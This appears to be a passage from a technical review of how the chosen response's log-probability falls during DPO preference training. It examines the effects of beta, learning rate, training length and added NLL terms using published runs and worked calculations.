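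The starting probabilities are also far from those of real responses. A drop from 0.12 to 0.02 is 1.8 nats, while Shen and colleagues found that the chosen responses in UltraFeedback were about 250 nats less likely than the model's own. Much of that gap may come from differences in length, which the artificial model doesn't have.

On-policy data do not seem to prevent the fall. The chosen log-probability fell in three cases where the model had written its own responses: Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, Shen and colleagues' iterative training, and the refusal runs with sampled pairs. Results are mixed when the responses come from other sources. On UltraFeedback, Tajwar and colleagues saw a rise and Hugging Face saw a fall. On TL;DR, one result was a rise and the other was a fall.

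The KL argument gives a reason for this difference, since it rules out an average rise in the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses only when the model wrote them itself. Both rose in the Mistral run that Yuan and colleagues plot, which was possible because the TL;DR summaries date from 2020, before Mistral existed.

Yan and colleagues may still be right that on-policy data lead to a slower or smaller fall, or to a better model. Testing whether the fall is slower or smaller would require training two copies of one model on the same prompts with the same settings, one on the model's own responses and the other on responses from another source. The preferred and rejected responses would also need to differ by the same amount in both datasets, because two samples from one model usually resemble each other more than responses from two different models do.

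## How beta and the learning rate affect the fall

The model and the preference pairs determine whether a small DPO step raises or lowers the chosen log-probability. Beta and the learning rate affect the size of the change. Both are positive factors in the one-step equation, so doubling either one doubles a small change without reversing its direction. Over a whole run, beta also determines how far apart the chosen and rejected log-probabilities must move before the updates fade.

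### How wide the gap can grow

At a margin of 4, a pair's gradient weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, is only 0.018, so the pair hardly affects training any more. The table shows how much the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities must grow to reach that margin. The last column assumes that the chosen log-probability falls by 1.2 nats for every nat the gap grows, as in the Zephyr-7B-beta log.

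| Beta | Growth of the gap at a margin of 4, in nats | Change in the chosen response at that ratio, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | -9.6 |
| 0.1 | 40 | -48 |
| 0.01 | 400 | -480 |

A smaller beta therefore allows a much larger fall but doesn't cause one. If the chosen response instead gained 0.2 nats for every nat of growth, the same three betas would allow gains of 1.6, 8 and 80 nats.

A log-probability can't rise above 0, but it has no lower limit. If a chosen response starts at -250 nats, its rise can contribute at most 250 of the 400 nats needed at a beta of 0.01. At least 150 must come from a fall in the rejected response's log-probability.

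The gaps in the table mark where the updates fade. A run with a small beta may end long before then.

### How large each step is

In plain gradient descent, cutting beta from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first step ten times smaller, as would cutting the learning rate by the same factor. A small beta would therefore slow training as well as let the model move further from the reference model.

Most DPO runs use Adam, which divides the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. This removes most of the factor of beta, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows by writing Adam's update as

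$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon/\beta}$$

Here $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, both without the factor of beta, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$. Beta appears only next to $\epsilon$, so it makes almost no difference unless beta is extremely small. Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation works well for betas between 0.01 and 0.2, a range that covers most published runs.

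Two Adam runs with betas of 0.1 and 0.01 should therefore start out almost identically and separate as the gap grows. Once the gap has grown by 10 nats, the gradient weight is 0.27 in the first run and 0.48 in the second. Adam offsets part of this difference too, since it rescales gradients that have become smaller overall, but it can't offset differences between pairs in the same batch. At a beta of 0.1, a pair whose gap has grown by 40 nats has about 4% of the weight of a pair whose gap hasn't changed. At 0.01 it still has 80% of that weight, so its gap keeps growing.

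#### Steps that are too large

The one-step equation holds only for small steps. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) relies on the same assumption in its proofs, and justifies it by the small learning rates, bounded gradients and gradient clipping of ordinary training. With larger steps, a second term becomes important:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx A\eta + B\eta^2$$

The change in the chosen response's log-probability is the sum of two terms. The first is given by the one-step equation and is proportional to the learning rate. The second comes from the curvature of the log-probability and grows with the square of the learning rate. If the terms are +0.4 and -0.1 nats at some learning rate, the chosen response gains 0.3 nats. At five times that rate, with the same model, pair and beta, the terms would be +2.0 and -2.5, and the chosen response would lose 0.5 nats.

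There is some reason to expect the second term to be negative. If two tokens are equally likely, raising one token's score by 1 adds 0.38 nats to its log-probability, while lowering the score by 1 removes 0.62. Updates that move the score up and down by equal amounts therefore reduce the average log-probability. In a real network, the scores also depend on the weights in a complicated way, so the second term can have either sign.

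### A sweep of beta alone

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3 4B Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, with 14 betas from 0.0005 to 0.3. The runs lasted six epochs and used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a fixed peak learning rate of 2e-4. Each beta except the two largest had two to five repeats. Since only beta changed, this is one of the cleanest comparisons available, though Kruzhilov recorded the gap but not the log-probability of the chosen responses.

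The table shows six of the betas, each at the epoch with the lowest validation loss. This version of the loss leaves out beta so that the runs are comparable. The second and fourth columns can be calculated from the others.

| Beta | Gap growth for a margin of 4 | Average gap growth reached | Margin reached | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 0.010 |
| 0.075 | 53 | 21.9 | 1.6 | 0.066 |
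| 0.01 | 400 | 75.1 | 0.75 | 0.540 |
| 0.0025 | 1,600 | 152 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 28.1 | 0.03 | 0.353 |
| 0.0005 | 8,000 | 16.2 | 0.01 | 0.042 |

At a beta of 0.3, the gap grew almost to the point where the updates fade. At 0.01, it grew less than a fifth of the way to the corresponding point. Lowering beta from 0.3 to 0.0025, a factor of 120, made the final gap only about twelve times larger, so the simple calculation greatly overstates the effect of a small beta in a run of this length.

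At a beta of 0.0025, the gap grew by a median of 87 nats, but by more than 700 nats for 5% of the pairs.

Below 0.0025 the gap shrinks again because the steps are too small. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training on a pair stalls once the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, drops below a threshold $\tau$, where $\Delta$ is the growth of the gap. Solving for the gap at that point gives

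$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

A run with beta below $2\tau$ never starts learning, and the gap is widest when beta is about $4.6\tau$. With the threshold $\tau$ at 0.0006, the predicted peak is at a beta of 0.0028, close to the observed one. This isn't an independent test, since the threshold comes from the same sweep.

The lower end of the curve should matter much less with Adam. In runs on UltraFeedback with AdamW, a common version of Adam, Kruzhilov found that models stayed close to the reference at betas of one millionth or less, which nobody would normally choose. Models clearly learned at a beta of 0.001.

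#### The same loss with a different gap

Other runs in the same study changed beta and the learning rate together, keeping their product constant. On UltraFeedback, one setting used a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 1e-3, and the other used a beta of 0.02 and a learning rate of 5e-4. After six epochs of SGD, the average validation losses over four repeats were nearly equal, at 0.5210 and 0.5219, but the average KL divergence from the reference model was 0.814 nats per token with the smaller beta and 0.278 with the larger one.

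A gap of 100 nats at a beta of 0.01 gives the same margin, and so the same loss, as a gap of 50 nats at a beta of 0.02. Two runs can therefore have the same loss curve even if their chosen responses have lost very different amounts of probability. Since both settings changed, the comparison doesn't show which one caused the difference in KL divergence.

### Sweeps that follow the chosen responses

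Two studies from 2024 swept beta and also tracked the chosen responses.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using seven values of beta for each size. Every model went through SFT on the same dataset, then one epoch of DPO with a learning rate of 5e-7 and batches of 128 pairs. Within each model size, only beta changed. The optimizer was RMSProp, which divides updates by the recent size of the gradient, so a smaller beta shouldn't have slowed the early steps much.

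Models trained with smaller betas ended training further from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. Under the same settings, the smallest model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones, so beta alone didn't determine the distance.

Rafailov and colleagues took the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability on held-out data, reversed its sign, and plotted win rates against the square root of the result. The square root exists only if the average change is negative, so the chosen responses in the plotted runs had lost probability on average. The plot looks much like the one for KL divergence, with win rates rising at first and then declining as the models move further from the reference model. This resemblance suggests that smaller betas also gave larger falls, though the study doesn't list the falls by beta.

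These models had already learned from the TL;DR summaries during SFT, so the probability of the chosen responses had less room to rise. The sweep is therefore better evidence of how beta affects the size of a fall that was likely anyway than of whether changing beta could turn the fall into a rise.

The same study includes a much smaller experiment, in which a recurrent network chooses among three actions at each step. The researchers trained it with SFT on three sequences and then with DPO on a single pair drawn from them, using betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. With all three betas, a substantial share of the probability went to sequences outside the training data, and they describe the trends as consistent. But the DPO curves were noisy, and in one run at 0.1 the chosen sequence appeared to keep much of its probability. They repeated that setting three more times and saw similar noise. In a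 sweep with a single run per beta, such noise could easily look like an effect of beta.

#### Command R

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used two much larger models, the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R. They tested six betas and trained for at most one epoch, in batches of 32 pairs. One dataset was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs and 647 for evaluation. The other was a private collection of more than 100,000 examples, including conversations in several languages, code and safety data.

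The log-probability of chosen responses on held-out pairs decreased during DPO training. In the plots, the setting with the widest gap between chosen and rejected responses typically also had the lowest chosen log-probability. A small beta should have this effect if the data already lower the log-probability of the chosen responses.

Shi and colleagues plot the curves but don't include a table of the falls. The plots show averages per token, so they don't give the falls for whole responses.

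Beta also may not have been the only setting that changed. The peak learning rate was either 5e-6 or 1e-5, and the paper doesn't list the rate for each run. The researchers considered every 50 steps whether to stop a run early, so some runs may have been shorter than others. Their results show that the fall occurs in models of this size at learning rates 10 to 20 times those in the Pythia sweep, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much a given change in beta adds to the fall.

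### A log with a beta of 0.01

Hugging Face's log for zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora gives exact values for one run, which lasted one epoch on UltraFeedback with batches of 64 pairs and a peak learning rate of 5e-6. The run used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the model's frozen weights at reduced precision.

The model card doesn't list beta, but between steps 100 and 200 the chosen reward fell by 0.2755 and the chosen log-probability fell by 27.55 nats, so beta was 0.01. The table shows the rewards on held-out pairs converted to nats.

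| Step | Held-out loss | Chosen, change in nats | Rejected, change in nats | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.679 | +4.5 | +1.2 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 0.615 | -23.0 | -50.2 | 27.2 |
| 300 | 0.593 | -44.4 | -85.1 | 40.7 |
| 500 | 0.568 | -72.2 | -124.1 | 51.9 |
| 700 | 0.549 | -84.0 | -149.0 | 65.0 |
| 900 | 0.548 | -86.3 | -152.7 | 66.4 |

The final fall of 86 nats is nearly twice the fall in the Zephyr-7B-beta log. The loss on the held-out pairs stayed below its starting value of 0.693 throughout, so from step 200 on the run meets both of Razin and colleagues' conditions on data outside the training set too. The accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests the averages cover 256 pairs, four times as many as in the other log.

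By the end of training, the gap had grown by 66 nats, only a sixth of the 400 that a margin of 4 requires at this beta. The gradient weight at the average margin was still 0.34, about two thirds of its initial value. The curve levelled off because a cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate to about a fifth of its peak by step 700 and about a hundredth by step 900. With more training at the peak rate, the chosen responses would probably have fallen further.

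After one epoch, the log probability of the chosen responses in the Zephyr-7B-beta run had fallen by only about 5 nats, compared with 86 here. A tenfold difference in beta could explain much of that gap, but the runs also differ in batch size, planned length of training and which weights they update, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of beta.

By the end of training, the chosen responses in this run had lost 0.56 nats of log-probability for each nat lost by the rejected ones, close to the 0.54 in Zephyr-7B-beta. This would be expected if beta mainly affects how far the two log-probabilities move, but the runs differ in so many ways that the match could be a coincidence.

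#### A beta that changes during training

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* reports another large fall in the probability of chosen responses at a beta of 0.01, for Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR. Chosen responses also lost probability when Yuan and colleagues trained the same model on that dataset at a beta of 0.1, although the studies' other settings differ.

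The paper compares DPO with a new loss, SquaredPO, in which each response has its own beta:

$$\beta_\theta(y) = \beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The effective beta rises as a response becomes less likely. With a starting beta of 0.01, it reaches 0.9 once a response has lost 4.5 nats. If the rejected response falls by that much and the chosen one stays the same, the margin is about 4. Ordinary DPO with the same starting beta needs a gap of 400 nats to reach that margin.

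With SquaredPO, the chosen responses still lost probability, but much less, and the most extreme drops disappeared. This fits the idea that the fall is smaller when the loss flattens sooner. SquaredPO also penalizes drops in the chosen response's probability more strongly. A drop of 4.5 nats now reduces the margin by about 4, instead of 0.045. The improvement may come from this stronger penalty as much as from the smaller gap, so the comparison doesn't test beta alone.

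### Changing the learning rate

There is much less evidence on the learning rate. Razin and colleagues varied only the learning rate in their one-token experiment and saw little difference, but each run used just one prompt and a one-word answer.

In the QLoRA run, the larger learning rate may have done more than speed up a change already under way. The learning rate rose from zero to its peak over roughly the first 100 steps, while the log probability of the chosen responses rose by 4.5 nats. Over the next 100 steps, with the learning rate near its peak, the log probability fell by 27.5 nats. The learning rates in the second period add up to about twice those in the first, so if the learning rate only scaled the change, the log probability should have risen by about another 9 nats. Either the larger steps had a different effect or the gradients had changed by then, and one run isn't enough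 to tell which.

Several studies have swept the learning rate for other purposes. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tested at least six betas per training method on UltraFeedback, most of them with several learning rates between 3e-7 and 1e-6. Its main comparison keeps the best learning rate for each beta and plots win rates against KL divergence. This is a sensible way to find good settings, but two points on the curve can differ in learning rate as well as beta.

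*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) varied the learning rate at a beta of 0.2, then varied beta at the best learning rate, 5e-6. The model had to decide whether two texts were paraphrases, with the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect label as the rejected one. Accuracy varied modestly in both sweeps. The researchers explain the beta results by saying that a smaller value weakens the preference signal and a larger one can make the updates too aggressive. This explanation treats beta as a step size, which is correct for SGD but mostly wrong for Adam when beta is near 0.2.

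Accuracy on such a task doesn't show whether the correct label became more or less likely. The same problem affects the sweeps in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which vary the learning rate, beta and batch size for a family of open models and compare benchmark scores.

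## How the fall develops over training

The log-probability of the chosen responses may fall from the first steps, or it may rise for a while and then fall below its starting value. Either curve may flatten towards the end. Even if two runs both end 20 nats below their starting values, the shape of each curve determines how much of the fall a developer could have avoided by stopping earlier.

In several runs, the probability of the preferred responses fell steadily. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell throughout. Yin and colleagues saw the same in their code models, where the log-probability of the rejected programs and their close variants fell furthest. They measured every 100 updates, so they could have missed a shorter rise. In an artificial example from Cho and colleagues, the probabilities of both the preferred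 and rejected responses kept falling towards zero.

A plot that begins before DPO can show a rise followed by a fall, even if the log-probability falls steadily throughout DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* follows Pythia 410M across the switch from SFT to DPO, after which the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses decline. Suppose SFT raises the chosen log-probability from -130 to -100 nats and DPO then lowers it to -112. The 12-nat drop during DPO counts as a fall, although the log-probability is still 18 nats higher than before SFT.

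### GPT-2 Medium over 1,000 epochs

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* reports a far longer run, in which GPT-2 Medium trained on the same 100 Anthropic-HH pairs for 1,000 epochs. The table shows the average log-probabilities in nats.

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -247.2 | -258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | -280.5 | -334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | -308.3 | -436.9 | 128.6 |

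Dividing the changes by the number of epochs gives the speed of the fall.

| Epochs | Chosen, fall per epoch | Rejected, fall per epoch | Growth of the gap per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0.336 | 0.764 | 0.427 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

The log-probability of the chosen responses fell about eleven times more slowly in the later stretch, mainly because the gradient weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, shrank. If beta was 0.1, the gap's 42-nat increase by epoch 100 corresponds to a margin of 4.2, which reduces the weight from 0.5 to 0.014. By epoch 1,000 the margin would be 11.7 and the weight less than 0.00001.

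The gap still grew by 75 nats after epoch 100, which is surprising with weights that small. For a single pair under plain gradient descent, the gap eventually grows with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about $2.3/\beta$ nats, or 23 nats at a beta of 0.1. A beta near 0.03 would fit the observed growth. An optimizer such as Adam, which partly makes up for shrinking gradients, might also explain it. In either case, the fall slows down but has no lower limit.

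Some pairs also stop contributing to the gradient sooner than others. The same study added up each pair's gradient weight over a run with 1,000 pairs. The top tenth of pairs accounted for 11% of the total after one epoch, 32% after 100 and 44% after 1,000. Late updates therefore come disproportionately from a minority of difficult pairs. These updates change parameters that the model uses for every response, so a chosen response can keep losing probability long after the model has separated it from the rejected response in its pair.

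The shrinking weight explains only part of the slowdown. It multiplies the changes in both responses, so on its own it would have slowed both by the same factor. But the rejected responses slowed only about sevenfold, less than the chosen ones. For each nat the rejected responses lost, the chosen ones lost 0.44 nats before epoch 100 and 0.27 afterwards, so the direction of the updates must have changed as well as their size.

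Training this long on 100 pairs is very unlike ordinary practice, in which a model sees each pair one to three times. The run showed the model about as many examples as one and a half epochs on UltraFeedback would, 100,000 in total, but they were all repeats of the same 100 pairs. The table has only three readings, so it also can't show whether the chosen log-probability rose briefly between epochs 1 and 100.

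Larger models can reach the slow stage much sooner. When the same researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the top tenth of pairs accounted for 42% of the total weight after two epochs and 52% after three. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the figures were 40% and 44%. The researchers don't report the chosen log-probabilities in those runs.

The fall can speed up even as the loss saturates. In the Zephyr-7B-beta log, the log-probability of held-out chosen responses fell by about 5 nats in the first epoch, 13 in the second and 27 in the third, while the training loss dropped to 0.005. In the zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora log, the fall levelled off because the learning rate had almost reached zero, not because the loss had saturated. Readers can tell these two causes apart by checking the margin and the learning rate where the curve flattens.

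### A rise followed by a fall

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, tracked the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses during DPO on Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, a small chat model. The chosen log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected one fell throughout. They plot the curves but don't state how large the rise was or at which step it ended.

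They also plotted the chosen response's squared gradient norm minus the inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients. In the one-step equation, the sign of this difference determines whether the chosen response's probability rises or falls. The difference was positive at first and later became negative, matching the turn in the curve.

The sign can change even if the angle between the gradients stays the same. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.85 and both have a length of 10. The quantity is then 100 - 85 = 15, so the chosen response gains probability. As it becomes more likely, its gradient tends to shrink, while the gradient of the increasingly unlikely rejected response tends to grow. If the lengths become 9 and 12, the quantity is 81 - 91.8 = -10.8, and the chosen response loses probability. The early steps can thus cause the later reversal by making the chosen response more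 likely and the rejected response less likely, as the developers intended.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* offers a related explanation. Early in DPO, the direct upward push on the chosen response's probability is stronger than the squeezing effect. The squeezing effect grows as the rejected response becomes very unlikely, and eventually it outweighs the push. These influences accumulate within and across epochs, so analyzing the first step can't predict when the probability will start to fall.

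The turn isn't inevitable, at least within a short run. In another experiment, Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to the question "11 × 12 = ?" from the same Qwen model and used five correct answers as preferred and five wrong ones as rejected. The preferred answers gained probability on average. This experiment used a single prompt with a short answer, a setting with much less interference between examples.

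Plain DPO on UltraFeedback reportedly shows noisier and less stable trends, in curves smoothed with an exponential moving average. This smoothing can hide a turn or make it appear late. If each plotted value is 99% the previous one and 1% the new reading, the curve trails a steady trend by about 99 steps, and a rise that lasts only 50 steps may be barely visible.

#### The vision-language run

*ACPO* reports a similar curve for InternVL3, a vision-language model, trained for one epoch on about 320,000 pairs with a beta of 0.1, a peak learning rate of 1e-6 and a batch size of 32. Under plain DPO, the chosen reward rose, then declined markedly after about step 1,000 and ended near +2, while the rejected reward ended near -25. With beta at 0.1, these rewards mean that the log-probability of the chosen responses ended about 20 nats above its value under the reference model, and that of the rejected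 responses about 250 nats below.

An epoch has about 10,000 steps, so the turn came roughly a tenth of the way through. The model had not yet trained on any pair twice, which rules out repetition as the cause. The learning rate is also an unlikely trigger, because it had finished rising at around step 500 and was still close to its peak at step 1,000.

The probability of preferred responses ended the run above its value under the reference model, so it fell only relative to its peak. A developer would have reported a larger gain by stopping at step 1,000, or a fall by starting to log there.

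Even the starting value is a little uncertain. With the paper's modified loss, the chosen reward settles near +10 in one plot but only about 8.5 above its initial value in another. The implicit reward is zero before training, so the first reading may have been taken after some training had already raised it to about +1.5. The difference could also come from rounding. If the plain-DPO curve began at a similar reading, its gain from there was about 5 nats instead of 20.

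By the end of training, the average margin was about 27. A pair with that margin has a gradient weight of about two trillionths, so nearly all of the remaining updates must have come from pairs with much smaller margins.

#### How far repeated data matter

Yan and colleagues also saw a rise followed by a fall in the artificial model they trained for 500 epochs. In the on-policy version, the probability of the best response rose from 0.12 to a peak of about 0.6, a gain of 1.6 nats in log probability, before it declined.

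They acknowledge that their model sees the same few examples repeatedly, whereas developers typically run DPO for one epoch. But they point out that a token can recur in many different responses, so even a single epoch repeats tokens. This makes a turn within one epoch plausible, and the InternVL3 run had one. It doesn't show that the timing would carry over to real training, because a real token appears in a different context each time and the artificial model has only four prompts.

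The chosen log-probability fell even when Shen and colleagues generated new pairs for every round of iterative training, although their curves don't follow the same set of responses from round to round.

### Stopping early

If the chosen log-probability rises before it falls, a developer can avoid a net fall by stopping early enough. If it falls from the first step, stopping early only reduces the fall, and usually also reduces the gap between chosen and rejected responses. In the GPT-2 Medium run, the chosen log-probability fell by 61 nats after epoch 1. Stopping at epoch 100 would have avoided 28 nats of that fall, but the gap would have been 54 nats instead of 129.

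A common rule is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. This would have avoided almost the whole fall in the Zephyr-7B-beta run but almost none of it in the zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora run. In the Zephyr-7B-beta log, the held-out loss was lowest at step 400, when the log-probability of the chosen responses had fallen by 0.2 of the eventual 45 nats. In the zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora log, the held-out loss was still decreasing slowly near the end, by which time the log-probability of the chosen responses had fallen by 86 nats.

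A stricter rule is to keep only checkpoints with a positive chosen reward. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* gives this some support, since the sign of the chosen reward was a better guide to quality than the margin or the accuracy. One of its 16 DPO configurations improved the agent on airline, retail and banking tasks, while another scored only 0.01 on banking. But the configurations varied beta and the learning rate as well as the number of steps, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of stopping time.

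The stricter rule would have kept the checkpoint from step 300 of one Zephyr run and from step 100 of the other, which used QLoRA. By step 100 of the QLoRA run, the gap had grown by only 3.3 nats, so the model had learned very little from the preference data. In the InternVL3 run, the rule would probably never have stopped training, because the chosen reward was still positive at the end.

Evidence conflicts on whether shorter training gives a better model. Tunstall and colleagues kept the three-epoch version of Zephyr because it did best on a chat benchmark, even though it had the largest fall. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by contrast, found that DPO models trained on the full dataset scored lower than those trained on the 100,000 samples used for its main results, as judged by a reward model standing in for humans. The paper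 suggests overfitting to the training prompts as the cause but doesn't test this, and it measures performance rather than the chosen log-probability.

Yan and colleagues also suspected overfitting when they trained Baichuan2 33B, because its accuracy improved much more slowly after the second epoch. Accuracy can't show whether the chosen responses were losing probability by then.

A direct test would be to train copies of one model for one, two and three epochs, with the other settings fixed, and compare the log-probabilities of the chosen responses. No such comparison seems to have been published. Checkpoints from a single run aren't a substitute, because the learning-rate schedule depends on the planned length. With a linear decay to zero, the learning rate after one epoch is still two thirds of its peak in a three-epoch run, but zero in a one-epoch run. Developers therefore can't use the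 5-nat drop by the end of Zephyr-7B-beta's first epoch to determine how large the drop would have been in a one-epoch run.

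## How the curves change when a term for the chosen response is added

The DPO loss doesn't directly reward a high probability for the chosen response, so some researchers add a term that does, or reduce how strongly the loss lowers the probability of the rejected response. The most useful experiments train the same model on the same pairs with and without the change, so any difference between the curves comes from the loss.

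### An NLL term on school mathematics

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, ran an early comparison of this kind with Llama 2 70B Chat. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K problems. Solutions with the right final answer served as chosen responses and those with a wrong answer as rejected ones, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The loss combines DPO with a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, the same loss that SFT uses, on the chosen response:

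$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

Here $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. Pang and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 2 and used 1. (The developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4 340B also added NLL terms.)

With an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the NLL term starts out weaker than the DPO term for a 200-token solution. The DPO term pushes the chosen log-probability up with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.05 at the start, while the NLL term adds 1/200, or 0.005. The DPO weight shrinks as the margin widens and the NLL weight stays the same, so the two are equal at a margin of about 3, and the NLL term is stronger after that.

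Cho and colleagues write the NLL term without dividing by length. They calculate that with the same beta and $\alpha$, this term outweighs the DPO part at least tenfold from the first step. Two papers that report an $\alpha$ of 1 may therefore have used very different losses.

Pang and colleagues trained with a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of 7e-7 and batches of 16 pairs. They started from either the chat model or a copy trained with SFT on the chosen solutions.

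| Starting model | Loss | Chosen log-probability | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | DPO | falls | 61.8% |
| Chat model | DPO + NLL | rises | 73.1% |
| After SFT on chosen solutions | DPO | falls more steeply | 60.3% |
| After SFT on chosen solutions | DPO + NLL | rises | 73.1% |

The margin grew in all four runs. Pang and colleagues plot the curves without listing values, so the table shows only the direction of each change. The curves track the probability of training sequences, so part of the rise may be memorization. Still, the chosen solutions gained probability beyond what SFT on those same solutions had given them.

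DPO with the NLL term raised the log-probability of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones, whereas SFT alone raised the log-probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. On both datasets, the chosen log-probability barely rose with plain DPO and rose noticeably with the NLL term. When training started from the chat model, accuracy after one round was again higher with the term, at 84.8% against 82.8% on ARC and 17.7% against 12.4% on MATH. Since the term improved accuracy even where plain DPO caused no fall, preventing a fall can't be the whole reason for the improvement on GSM8K.

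### A smaller fall with lower accuracy

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, found the opposite effect on accuracy. They trained Gemma 1.1 7B to solve mathematics problems over several turns, in which it could run Python code and read the results. Their version of DPO ignores the Python interpreter's output. They trained for three rounds, with new pairs in each, using a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 4e-7.

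The log-probabilities below are smoothed values, in nats, from step 200 of the third round.

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn DPO | -166 | -350 | 184 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Multi-turn DPO + NLL | -126 | -222 | 96 | 81.7% | 49.5% |

With the NLL term, the log-probability of the chosen responses was 40 nats higher than without it, and that of the rejected responses was 128 nats higher. Xiong and colleagues don't give the values from before training, so the table doesn't show whether the chosen log-probability rose or fell in either run. By the third round, the runs differed in more than the loss, because each had its own model, which had written its own pairs. A model whose outputs have become less varied gives them a higher probability before the round begins. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the NLL term caused such a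 loss of variety and that this hurt the later rounds.

Xiong and colleagues also suggest that the term for the chosen response helps only when the starting model has had too little SFT on the task. To test this, they cut SFT to 100 steps and ran a single round. Accuracy on GSM8K was 61.0% with the term and 57.8% without it. But Pang and colleagues gained 12.8 percentage points from the term even after SFT on the chosen solutions. The amount of SFT may explain the difference, since Xiong and colleagues had trained their main model on 510,000 solutions for three epochs.

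The learning rate may matter too. In Xiong and colleagues' preliminary runs, plain DPO ruined the model's reasoning within a few steps at a rate of 1e-6, but not at lower rates. Pang and colleagues used a rate between 1e-6 and those lower rates, so their plain-DPO baseline might have been stronger at a lower rate.

### Why the term can reduce the fall without reversing it

In the one-step equation for plain DPO, the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one have the same weight. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, give each its own weight, here $w^+$ and $w^-$:

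$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(w^+\,\|g^+\|^2 - w^-\,g^+ \!\cdot g^-\big)$$

Adding a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term for the chosen response increases $w^+$ by $\alpha/|y^+|$ and does not change $w^-$. Pushing down the rejected response still lowers the chosen response's probability as a side effect, so that probability rises only if the stronger upward push outweighs this effect.

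In the invented pair from the earlier table for which both responses' probabilities fell, the squared gradient norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product of the two gradients is 5. The chosen response's probability rises only if $w^+$ is more than 1.25 (5/4) times $w^-$. The table shows what happens with a beta of 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 1 and a 200-token response, assuming the gradients stay the same.

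| Loss | Margin | $w^+$ | $w^-$ | Chosen change divided by learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | -0.050 |
| DPO + NLL | 0 | 0.055 | 0.050 | -0.030 |
| DPO + NLL | 3 | 0.0097 | 0.0047 | +0.015 |

At the first step, the term makes the fall 40% smaller but doesn't reverse it. The ratio of the weights passes 1.25 at a margin of about 1.4, after which the chosen response's probability starts to recover. Whether it regains everything it lost depends on how long training continues. A larger $\alpha$ would make the recovery start earlier, and with $\alpha$ at 2.5 or more, this response's probability wouldn't fall at all.

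Raising $w^+$ also pushes the rejected response's probability upward, because the two responses' gradients overlap. In this example, the rejected response starts to gain probability once $w^+$ exceeds 1.8 times $w^-$. This could help explain why the rejected responses in Xiong and colleagues' run were much more probable with the NLL term.

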